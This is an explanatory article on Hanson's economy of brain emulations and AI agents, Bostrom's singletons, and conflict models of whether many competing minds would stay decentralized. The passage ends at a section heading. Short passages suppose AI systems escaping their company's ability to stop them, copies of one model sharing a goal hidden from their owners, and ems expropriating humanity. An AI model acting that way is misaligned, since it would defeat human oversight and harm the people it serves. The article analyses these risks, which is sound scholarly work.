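# Competitive economies of many AI agents and brain emulations: would they last?

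## Emulations, AI agents and the question of one power or many

Some economists and AI researchers expect a future in which artificial minds do most of the world's work. Since the 1990s, the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University has developed a version in which very many such minds work, trade and compete under markets and law, and no single person, company or machine controls the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also expect artificial minds to become powerful, but they think control is more likely to end up with one AI system, one group, or a coalition whose members have merged. They and Hanson disagree about whether a competitive economy of artificial minds would last.

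A brain emulation, which Hanson calls an "em", is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps and can act, buy, sell or make agreements. Hanson worked out his economy for emulations, but much of the current interest in it comes from the spread of AI agents.

### What a brain emulation is

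To emulate a brain, researchers would scan it, build a model of it and run the model on a computer. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) sets out the assumptions behind this, using "upload" for what Hanson later called an em. Suppose researchers learn how each small unit of the brain (a synapse, a cell, a cluster of cells) changes in response to the signals it receives. Suppose they can also take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. They could then assemble a model of the whole brain from models of its units. If those models were good enough, the whole would respond to the world much as the original person did, even if nobody understood how the brain as a whole thinks. Hanson compared this to moving an old program onto a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without knowing how the program works.

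With present methods, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians chemically preserve the dead tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The resulting wiring diagram does not show how strongly each connection acts, so researchers also need recordings of living brains to tune and test the model.

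*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches the outputs of the original, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which is not an emulation even if it imitates the writer's style very well. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

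To build a present-day AI system, engineers choose a general structure, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until it does well on large amounts of text, images or practice tasks. Its skills and goals come from that training. An em is copied from a human brain, so it starts with that person's memories, habits and motives, and it is hard to change. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that brains will remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganize an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. Engineers can redesign and retrain an AI system as often as they can pay for it, so an AI system is more likely than an em to undergo the rapid self-improvement that Yudkowsky fears.

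### Copying, speeding up and pausing a mind

Both kinds of mind are software, so they can be copied, unlike human workers. To copy an em, one reads out its current state and writes it into a second machine. The two minds start with the same memories and skills, but their experiences differ from then on. All the copies descended from one original make up a copy clan. A firm could pay once to train an em for a job and then make a million copies, each ready to start work. Copying also makes theft more serious. Hanson warned in 1994 that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, the upload might end up with millions of enslaved duplicates.

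An em's speed depends on its hardware. Hanson calls an em that runs at a thousand times human speed a kilo-em, and one that runs at a thousandth of human speed a milli-em. A kilo-em would experience a year in just under nine hours, while a milli-em would take nearly three years to experience a day. He estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An hour of subjective thought would therefore cost about the same at any speed in that range, but a faster em would finish it sooner.

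Pausing a mind means saving its state and ceasing to run it. A paused mind takes up storage but does not think or age, and when restarted it continues from where it stopped. Saved copies also serve as backups. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of their own experience, so an em restored after an accident need lose only the last few minutes.

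AI agents already have most of these properties. A trained model is a set of files, and the company that holds the files can run many instances at once, buy faster hardware for them, or stop an agent and restart it from its stored records.

### Singletons, multipolar outcomes and the routes between them

Hanson doubts that the future will bring a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A singleton's powers would include the ability to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, with several or many independent powers and no singleton.

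A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom allows that it might contain an enormous variety of independent agents, each with its own goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and that a machine at the top might do no more than guarantee security in the background. Counting the minds, firms or owners in an economy is therefore not enough to tell whether the world is multipolar. A billion AI agents could trade freely under a power that none of them could ever challenge. Hanson's picture requires both a lively market and the absence of any such power above it.

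A world of many powers might turn into a singleton by three main routes.

*One project pulls ahead.* A company, state or AI system makes a breakthrough that its rivals cannot match quickly enough. Bostrom's examples are a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. The leader could then use its advantage to stop others from catching up.

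*Agents merge, or the strong absorb the weak.* Separate agents might replace themselves with one agent that has one set of goals, or bind themselves so tightly that they act as one. Bostrom describes how this could happen without conquest, through a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can monitor and enforce compliance, the rest benefit from adopting it too. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate all of world society, its followers together form a singleton. He thinks a singleton could also form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same values.

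*Governments centralize control on purpose.* States might decide that arms races or other problems are too dangerous to leave to competing powers. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and suggests that another catastrophe could build support for a stronger institution. He also grants that people may resist a singleton if its drawbacks and risks outweigh its benefits.

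Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. His main historical evidence is the growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because larger units can still compete with each other. Hanson also sees groups getting bigger with each era and extrapolates to groups of a trillion members in the next one, but he expects them to keep competing. Technology could also push either way. Bostrom lists better surveillance and lie detection among the things that would help a singleton form, and cryptography among those that would hinder one that relied on strong central control.

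He thinks a singleton could be good or bad. A good one could prevent arms races and keep evolution among competing minds from producing a terrible outcome. But the whole civilization would fail with a bad one, because there would be no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it an example.

### Where the picture came from

In a 1994 essay in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology, Hanson asked what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to write human-level AI. He answered that the population of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, while wages fell and total wealth rose. Between 1998 and 2000 he wrote papers on very long-run economic growth. He described history as a series of growth modes, long periods during which the world economy doubled at a roughly constant interval,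 and asked how fast a next mode might be. In another 1998 paper, he modelled a race to colonize space and predicted that the racers would burn up resources that all of them shared. Bostrom cited this prediction as one reason to want a singleton, so he was drawing on Hanson's work well before the best-known quarrel on the subject.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had that argument in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky argued that a single AI system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else far behind, which they both called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many contributors and to spread among them. They debated the question again live in 2011. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) describes a society of emulations in full. He thought such a society might arrive within a century or so, and that its economy might double in size every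 few weeks.

### Which kind of mind is arriving first

Hanson began with emulations because he expected AI to develop slowly. In a talk with the same title as his book, *The Age of Em*, he said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years in AI how much of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no acceleration, which implies that the whole distance would take two to four centuries. The book therefore assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. The estimate relied on an informal poll and assumed a constant rate of progress, and AI development since then has made it look too slow.

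Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. Complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses exist only for very small animals. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) presents one for the male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain, whose team at Google worked on the map, write in *A connectomics milestone* (2026) that it covers over 166,000 neurons, more than any earlier map. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many, and they write that modelling it "remains out of reach". The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreaders had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording neural activity is further behind than mapping.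 No one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, cell by cell, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to stay extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future.

A wiring map is also far from a working mind. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that such a map records how many synapses join two neurons but omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of the cells. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and many viewers took it for an uploaded animal. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. The brain model uses simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, the team set the links between brain and body by hand, and the walking comes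 from controllers that others had already trained to imitate flies. The Carboncopies Foundation, a research group that promotes emulation, objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that with a body of that kind, even random signals could produce behaviour that looks like a fly's. Eon concedes most of the facts behind this objection, so the demonstration is poor evidence that anyone has emulated even a fly.

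Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, although the largest mouse sample that Zanichelli and colleagues list contains about 120,000. Stanford researchers want to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from data they will collect over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) mentions doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if the Stanford project succeeds, a model that learns to reproduce recordings may be a simulation in the sense above rather than an emulation.

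AI agents, meanwhile, are commercial products. Companies sell agents that write and test software, search the web, operate other programs and carry out tasks with many steps, while people set the goal and check the result. AI also does much of the work of brain mapping. Together with faster microscopes, it has helped to cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Trained AI may speed up the development of emulations, but it is clearly arriving before them.

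This is why people now apply Hanson's scenario to AI agents. Little of its economics depends on where the minds came from. The scenario needs workers that are software, hardware that factories can turn out quickly, and owners who compete. AI agents can be the software workers as well as ems could, to the extent that they can do the work. Hanson was looking beyond emulations before his book came out. *AI as Software Broad Analysis* (Hanson 2015) is his proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technology, for a study of AI as a form of software.

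Other parts of the scenario apply less easily to AI agents. Hanson could predict how ems would behave because they would be people, with human motives and a need for colleagues, and he could assume that nobody would be able to rebuild them into something else. He expects ems to trust their own copy clans more than people today trust their families. There is no such record of human behaviour to help predict what copies of a trained model would do, and the company that trained them may change them all with the next version.

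## What it means for such an economy to be decentralized and stable

In a decentralized economy, many separately controlled agents hold resources and decide for themselves, and no one can dictate to the rest. Whether an economy fits that description depends on whether one counts single minds, copy clans, the firms that employ them, or the states that hold territory and weapons. Power can be widely spread at one of these levels while a handful of actors hold nearly all of it at another. The economy Hanson describes would contain an enormous number of ems, but he expects most of them to descend from a small number of originals and live in a few very large cities.

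### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each participant's share of the total. If four firms each have a quarter of the market, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the index is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. It is close to zero when very many small firms divide the market, and it equals 1 when one firm has everything. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same index, which is four in the first market and about 1.9 in the second.

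An economy could have ten billion artificial minds and 5,000 firms of equal size, while all the minds descend from four originals and all the hardware is in two countries.

| Level | Shares | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds | ten billion equal shares | 0.0000000001 | ten billion |
| Firms | 5,000 equal shares | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| Copy clans | 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent | 0.30 | 3.3 |
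| States | 90 and 10 per cent | 0.82 | 1.2 |

Power in this economy is concentrated, even though a competition authority that looked only at firms would find nothing to worry about. The larger state could switch off nine-tenths of the minds, whoever employed them, and the largest clan could withdraw two-fifths of the workforce in a single strike. The clan has that power only if its members act together, and would lack it if copies of one mind competed with each other as strangers would.

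The index also depends on what the shares measure. An actor might have a small share of sales but a large share of computing hardware or weapons, and these probably matter more than sales in determining who could dictate to whom.

### Three senses of "stable"

Shares at one moment do not show whether the arrangement will last. People who call such an economy stable or unstable may have any of three conditions in mind.

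*No single actor gains by trying to seize everything.* This is close to what game theorists call an equilibrium, in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own strategy. *Competitive Equilibrium* traces the idea to Augustin Cournot's work on economic bargaining in 1838 and John Nash's formal version of 1949. An attack may not be worthwhile because rivals are too strong or because courts would punish it. Even without courts, actors who expect to deal with each other again may hold back. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) describes Michael Taylor's argument that cooperation without a government can last when its long-run benefits outweigh the short-run gain from cheating. That argument is weaker for an actor that hopes to take everything, because nobody will be left to punish it if it succeeds.

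*No group gains by merging into one agent.* In a Nash equilibrium, no actor can gain by changing its own strategy alone, but two or three actors might still gain by combining. In the imaginary economy above, a peaceful merger of the clans with 30 and 20 per cent would raise the clan index from 0.30 to 0.42 and put half of all minds under one set of goals.

*No ordinary growth or shock tips the system into monopoly.* The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society without a state in which several firms sell protection. He argued that one would come to dominate and finally become a monopoly, in effect a minimal state, although no one had set out to create one. The economist David Friedman, whom Powell and Stringham also discuss, thought, however, that rival police forces in one area would have reason to settle disputes by bargaining. A sudden discovery, a war or a fault that disables half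 the world's hardware could also leave one actor far ahead.

Small differences in growth can have the same effect if they persist. Suppose one of a hundred equal firms doubles in size every 20 years while the others take 24. It will grow from 1 per cent of the economy to half in about 800 years. If the doubling times are 20 and 24 *days*, this takes about 800 days. In both cases the firm must keep its advantage through about 40 doublings, and its rivals have that long to copy whatever it does better.

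### How long is long enough

This makes it hard to say how long a decentralized economy must last before it counts as stable. *Superintelligence 17*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario without a time limit. A reader comments on the guide that a world of emulations could begin with many powers but not keep them for long, since research on other kinds of AI would continue. If so, Hanson could be right about the first years of such an economy and Bostrom could still be right, because he predicts only that a singleton will form eventually.

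If an economy stayed decentralized for two calendar years, an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience two thousand years of it, while people who remained biological would have two years to adapt. Calendar time is the natural measure for those people. But a test of whether competition tends to destroy itself should count how many times the economy doubles, because that measures how much opportunity any advantage has had to build up.

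History offers some evidence, but it is hard to apply to such an economy. *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* treats both hegemony, where one power dominates, and a balance of power as conditions that can persist. Its examples of lasting balance include the Italic League of 1454, the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 and the Congress of Vienna of 1814. The Italian balance held for about forty years, less time than the fifteenth-century economy took to double. Since 1814 the world economy has doubled several times without any state taking control of all the others, but there were two world wars in that period. An economy that doubled every month would double as many times within a year.

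### Hirshleifer's model of rivals without a ruler

Whether anyone gains by attacking depends on how much more they can win with extra force. The economist Jack Hirshleifer of UCLA spent much of his career studying the choice between producing goods and taking other people's. As he puts it in *The Dark Side of the Force*, one can win a race by running faster or by tripping up one's opponent. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) asks when rivals can keep living side by side with no authority above them. Hirshleifer called this condition anarchy and insisted that it is not chaos. The examples in the 1996 reprint include states struggling over the world's resources, the gangs of Prohibition-era Chicago, gold miners defending their claims and male elephant seals fighting over females.

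Each side in the model divides its resources between production and fighting, which covers guards, weapons and fortifications as well as battles. The contested resources then divide according to

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sides' shares, F₁ and F₂ are their fighting efforts, and m measures how decisive fighting is. Suppose side 1 makes twice the effort of side 2. If m = 0.5, the ratio of the shares is √2 to 1, and side 1 gets about 59 per cent. If m = 1, it gets 67 per cent. If m = 2, the ratio is 4 to 1, and it gets 80 per cent.

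Those figures describe one round, but a side that wins resources can use them to fight harder in the next. Suppose both sides start equal and side 1 always devotes twice as large a fraction of its holdings to fighting. With m = 0.5, its share rises from 50 to 59 per cent, then to 63 and 65, and levels off at 67. The weaker side is poorer but survives. With m = 2, side 1's share rises from 50 to 80 per cent, then to 98.5, and after a third round side 2 has almost nothing. When m is below 1, each gain is smaller than the one before, but when m is 1 or higher, any lasting difference in effort compounds until one side has everything. Hirshleifer's first condition for rivalry to last is therefore that fighting must not be too decisive.

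His second condition is that each side's income must stay above the minimum it needs to survive. In the simplest version of the model, two equally capable sides each divide their resources between fighting and production to get the most output for themselves. Each then spends a fraction m/(2 − m) of its resources on fighting, which is a third when m = 0.5, a half when m = 2/3 and 82 per cent when m = 0.9. Each side still holds half of the resources, but less is left for production as m rises. If a side needs a fifth of what all the resources together could produce, the rivalry already breaks down when m passes 0.75.

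Anarchy can give way to a hierarchy with one side on top, or to what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, as fish do in the open sea. Hanson's race to colonize space, in which the racers burn up shared resources, looks more like amorphy than like a singleton.

The same formula gives a rough test for mergers. Suppose three powers each hold a third of the resources and make equal efforts. If two of them pool their forces, they have twice the effort of the third. With m = 2 they win 80 per cent together, or 40 per cent each, so both gain by merging. With m = 0.5 they win 59 per cent together, or about 29 per cent each, which is less than the third each would have had apart. The break-even point is again m = 1. This calculation leaves out the difficulty of reaching a deal and the danger that one partner cheats the other, though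 both might be small between copies of the same mind.

### How far the model applies

A low m offers much less protection if p is a chance of winning than if it is a share of the resources. *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* mentions the reading in which each side keeps its share after the conflict. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the same formula for the probability of victory, and the winner takes the resources of both sides. The weaker side in the first example would then have a 41 per cent chance of winning, but one of the two sides would lose everything in a single fight.

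The formula also makes the result depend only on the ratio of the two efforts, so ten guards against five have the same result as ten million against five million. If one side does not arm at all, the other can take everything with a single guard, so an unarmed peace is impossible. Other models use the difference between the efforts instead. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* analyses one of these and finds that it can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war. In that analysis, advances in weaponry are an important cause of conflict and less often end one.

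Hirshleifer treats each side as a single actor. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, models groups whose members would each like to leave the fighting to the others. Contrary to Hirshleifer's result, he finds that rivalry can last even when m is above 1, although it becomes easier to upset as m rises. If copies of one mind trust each other and willingly share the work of fighting, a copy clan comes closer to Hirshleifer's single actor, and the stabilizing effect that Hausken found in ordinary human shirking disappears.

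Hirshleifer's model leaves out law, trade and growth, all of which an economy of artificial minds would have. A court, or an alliance that always defended the victim, would greatly change the payoffs from fighting. With trade, an attacker could lose a supplier or customer by ruining its rival. In an economy that doubles every month, resources spent on weapons would otherwise have multiplied within the year. That is a reason to spend less on fighting, unless a side expects its rival to outgrow it and prefers to strike early.

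The model also leaves out copying. In the simple version, with m = 0.5, each side spends a third of its resources on fighting when there are two sides and 47 per cent when there are ten. If new rivals take few resources to make and only divide what already exists, their number might therefore rise until everyone is close to the survival minimum. But an additional agent who also produces makes the total larger, as Hausken points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*.

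Above all, nobody knows the value of m for conflicts among software minds. It might be high, because an attacker who finds a flaw in a widely used program can exploit it on every machine at once. Backups in many places and strong encryption would lower it. Whether a decentralized economy would last depends on m, so the model cannot settle the question.

### Some hard cases

A market split equally among ten firms has a Herfindahl index of 0.10. If the firms form a *cartel* and let one committee set their prices, the index for sales stays at 0.10. The firms have still not merged. Each keeps its own goals and can usually gain by secretly undercutting the others, which is why cartels often break up. A cartel becomes a merger of agents when its members can no longer leave, for example because they have rewritten their own software so that they cannot want to leave. Even then, a cartel that controls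 one product does not rule the world unless everyone else needs that product, as with computer chips.

The right to leave also helps to classify a *federation*. Members of the European Union keep their own armies and may withdraw, as Britain did, and *A Long Run Evolutionary Analysis of Group Conflict* lists the EU as an example of a balance of power. US states make many of their own laws, but the federal government has stronger forces than they do and does not let them secede. A worldwide federation like the United States would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, no matter how freely firms and minds competed inside it.

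Suppose one company runs a million agents with different goals, which bargain and compete with each other. These minds are highly diverse, and the market among them may work well. But the company can pause, retrain or delete any of them, so they hold their resources only as long as it allows. If it owned most of the world's hardware, the economy would have a single controller. That would change if the company could no longer stop its agents in practice, and it might not notice when this happened.

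The reverse case, in which *many owners run copies of one model* on their own hardware for their own purposes, is harder. As long as the copies do what their owners want, power lies with the owners and the economy is decentralized, even though every worker has the same mind. It may also be stable in the first two senses, because no owner can defeat the rest and none wants to merge. But all the copies share any flaw in the model. If the developer can change them all with an update, or if they share a goal that their owners don't know about, thousands of independent businesses could come under unified control within a day, a risk that the Herfindahl index for owners doesn't measure.

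## Hanson's economy of emulations, step by step

Copying and growth, which Hirshleifer's model leaves out, drive Hanson's economy. Hanson wrote *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* in the late 1990s, long before *The Age of Em*. The paper adds thinking machines to a standard model of economic growth to see what would happen to wages, population and output. The machines could be emulations or any other AI able to do a person's job.

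### Machines that first raise wages, then lower them

In 1821, David Ricardo saw that machines able to replace workers could push wages down, yet wages have mostly risen as machines spread. Hanson's explanation is that a machine *substitutes* for the person whose job it takes but *complements* everyone in other jobs, because their work is worth more when the machine does its part cheaply and well. Carriages made horses more useful, for example, but cars later replaced horses. Most workers therefore gain while machines do few jobs, but hardly any gain once machines can do nearly every job.

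In the simplest version of the model, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. With labour's exponent α = 0.25, one per cent more labour gives about a quarter of one per cent more output. Labour is the sum of human workers, H, and thinking machines, U, so L = H + U.

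Competition sets the wage at what one more worker would add to output, which is αY/L. As long as thinking machines cost too much to build, U is zero and wages rise in step with output per person. Investors start building machines when a machine's wage would cover the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. They keep building until the wage falls to the sum of those two costs. After that, human and machine wages both fall as fast as computer prices.

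Growth also speeds up. Let a be the yearly improvement in general technology, h the growth of the human population and c the rate at which computers get cheaper. Before thinking machines, steady growth is

(a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards it is

(a + (α + γ)c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets a at 1 per cent and h at 1.5 per cent, assumes computer prices halve every two years (so c is about 35 per cent) and uses α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, a doubling every 16 years. The second gives 45 per cent, a doubling every 18 months. In the second formula, the top of the fraction is five times as large because labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do, and the bottom is half as large because investors can turn output into more workers as well as more factories.

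After ten years at these rates, output would be about 90 times larger, but the number of workers, nearly all of them machines, would be about 2,900 times larger. Output per worker would fall to 1/32 of its starting level. If humans kept a constant share of total income through their investments, the average human would be nearly 80 times richer.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If all three exponents are a fifth larger, and general technology improves more slowly to keep today's growth rate the same, the new doubling time drops below six months. If customers insist on humans for some services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and human wages keep rising. Hanson calls his estimates conservative because he holds the pace of technology fixed, and when he lets technology improve with experience, growth can accelerate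 without limit. But he also assumes that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, which raises his growth estimates. He noted that a projection from past growth modes gave a median date of around 2025 for a jump of this size, which has not happened so far.

The change could be gradual for each worker. In a second version, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Suppose this advantage is three times greater in the job at the 75th percentile than in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three-quarters in four years.

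### Copying until the wage meets the cost

Suppose an em costs 2 an hour to run and its work earns 10. Anyone who makes another copy gains 8 an hour, so people make more copies. If the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same, each new worker adds less than the one before. With α = 0.25, the wage falls to 5.9 when the number of workers has doubled, to 3.5 when it has quadrupled and to 2.1 when it is eight times as large. At about 8.5 times the original number, the wage reaches 2, and another copy would earn no more than it costs to run. More factories would raise the wage until new copies brought it back down. A human who needs 5 an hour for food and rent cannot live on a wage of 2, however skilled.

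This result depends on competition among the ems. If only one clan had the necessary skill, and all its members acted together, it would earn the most by adding about a third more copies, with the wage still at 8. Wages fall to 2 only if rival clans undercut each other. Hanson thinks there will be enough rivals by the time a thousand humans have become ems and engineers know a thousand useful tweaks to em minds. Almost all wages would then be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, power and other utilities.

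That factor allows for rest. An em that works 12 hours out of 24 has to earn 4 an hour to pay for the whole day. Hanson therefore expects most work to go to "spurs", copies that an em makes for one task of perhaps an hour. By the end of the workday, a spur ends or retires to a much slower speed. It has no evenings or nights to pay for, so it can work for 2 an hour. Hanson estimates the saving at a factor of two or three, but nobody keeps what the spur learned. He expects ems to think of ending a spur less as death than as a decision not to remember an afternoon.

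### Who gets copied

When copies are this cheap, an employer has little reason to copy the second-best candidate. In the *Introduction* and opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects most ems to descend from the thousand humans best suited to em jobs, people as able and driven as Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state. In his talk slides, he puts the number under about 300. He expects many billions of ems and perhaps trillions. If there were a trillion ems and a thousand clans, each descended from one human, the average clan would have a billion members.

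Employers would often copy whole teams at once, and the members of a team would work, socialize and retire together. Hanson assumes that an em becomes less flexible with experience and, after a few subjective centuries, can no longer compete with younger ems. It would then retire and run at a slow speed, which costs very little.

### Speed, cities and growth

Hanson's typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. At that speed, a robotic body would feel natural if it were two millimetres tall, though most ems do office work in virtual reality. Ems crowd into a few cities because their speed makes signal delays seem longer. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which a typical em would experience as a tenth of a second. Over longer distances, the delay would exceed the em's reaction time and disrupt conversation. Hanson imagines tall, hot cities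 with computer hardware in about half of their volume and pipes for cooling and transport in the other half.

Hanson expects the em economy to double roughly every month, or faster. At a monthly doubling, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But a typical em would experience 83 years during each doubling, so growth would seem slower to it than our economy's growth seems to us. The era might last a year or two before something stranger replaced it.

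Hanson bases the monthly figure on how quickly present-day factories can produce their own mass in goods and on the pattern of earlier growth modes, not on the growth model, whose main example gives a doubling time of 18 months. Bryan Caplan, an economist and a colleague of Hanson's, criticized the figure in a 2016 review on Econlib, an economics website. He thinks the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because of too many political, technological and social bottlenecks, and that zoning rules alone might be enough to prevent it. In a later exchange, he put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million at most, even if ems arrive.

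Hanson replied that one could have used the same argument to rule out farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Hanson about much else, took his side in a comment on Caplan's review, asking which part of the infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. Caplan is right that we can infer little about permits, mines and power lines from a factory's output of machines, and the monthly figure remains a guess. But his bottlenecks are a better argument against that speed than against any large acceleration.

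Hanson also asked whether a city or nation would keep its obstacles to growth when removing them might let it quickly dominate the world. That incentive supports his case for fast growth but weakens his case for a world of many powers. Suppose the first em city starts with a thousandth of world output and doubles its output every month while everyone else grows at today's rate. It would match the rest of the world in ten months. Other cities would have to build or buy the same technology within that time.

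### Poor workers, or slaves

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes a similar economy more pessimistically. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a later part of the book's reading guide, he thinks the minds in such an economy might be much like slaves, even if they were legally free, and that employers might select minds that liked that condition. Very short lives might be the most efficient for some tasks. In the long run, minds with no conscious experience might earn the most, and an advanced civilization would then benefit nobody.

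In the discussion below the guide, Hanson objected that most people in history were poor without being slaves. He said ems would work long hours but would have no hunger, sickness or pain, and could live in virtual luxury. Another reader answered that ems indifferent to luxury would outcompete those who enjoyed it. Hanson agreed that an em's surroundings could not be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

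Caplan expects actual slavery. He thinks that most people, and so the law, would not regard ems as human, and that the first owners would copy the most docile, "robot-like" people they could find. He argues that threats, which work badly on employees who can leave, work well on those who cannot, and he cites the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's nuclear weapons in fear of their lives. In an answer that Hanson added to *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan wrote that if he is right, at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong. Hanson asked him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 80 per cent of the claims wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63 per cent from Caplan's own list and traced half of those to the assumption that ems would literally behave like robots.

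Hanson mainly replies that slavery has been rare and that fear is a poor way to get creative work out of people. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Low wages also remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the example above, an owner who pays 2 an hour to run a slave gains nothing over an employer who hires a free em for 2. That holds only if the slave does no more work than the free em, which Caplan disputes. Neither has evidence about workers whom an employer can copy, test and restore at will.

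Who is right matters a great deal to whether there are many powers or one. Clans hold power of their own if ems are free, but if ems are property, their owners hold that power, and a trillion ems might have only a handful of owners.

Keeping wages well above the cost of running an em would require limiting copying everywhere. A reader of the guide pointed out that enforcing such a limit would probably take a singleton, meaning a single ruler. Hanson likewise thinks that only strong global coordination, with strong surveillance, could do it, because weaker limits would favour whoever was best at evading them.

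### What humans live on

Humans earn no wages in this economy. They live far from the em cities, and most are comfortably retired on their investments. Their share of the world's wealth falls, but their total wealth rises fast. In Econlib (2011), Caplan summed up an earlier conversation with Hanson in the slogan "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who expected growing populations to become richer, and Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep wages near subsistence. Humans can grow richer while robots earn subsistence wages because humans own land, capital and machines, and most robots have only their labour to sell.

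That comfort depends on owning something. If 1,000 dollars of investments kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, they would be worth about 4 million after a year, but someone who started with nothing would still have nothing. Bostrom imagines a majority of humans as poor rentiers who live on savings or state subsidies and cannot afford the medicine and other technology around them. The guide to his book calls this unlikely, provided that humans begin with some capital, do not lose too much of it to theft or trickery, and do not multiply too fast. But even if humans were well off on average, those with no savings could still be poor.

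*Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* is Hanson's proposal for such people. It starts with a clear definition of the event, for example a fall in labour force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years. A fund splits each share into two claims, one that pays if the event happens and one that pays if it does not. The prices of the two claims must add up to the price of the share. If the share costs 100 and the first claim costs 5, a worker can pay 5 now and own the whole share if machines take most jobs. Investors who doubt that this will happen buy the other claim for 95. The scheme needs no government forecast, but the worker must still be able to afford the 5, and courts must still honour the claim after humans have lost their economic importance.

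Caplan doubts that ems would leave humans alone. He calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance in one human year is about 40 per cent. That figure assumes about a hundred generations a year. Typical ems, running at a thousand times human speed with 30 years to a generation, would go through about 33. The chance would then be about 15 per cent, which would still be alarming. Hanson offers only a "reasonable hope" that ems who share laws and financial systems with humans will leave them alone, and says he can promise little about what follows the em era.

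### What keeps this economy decentralized

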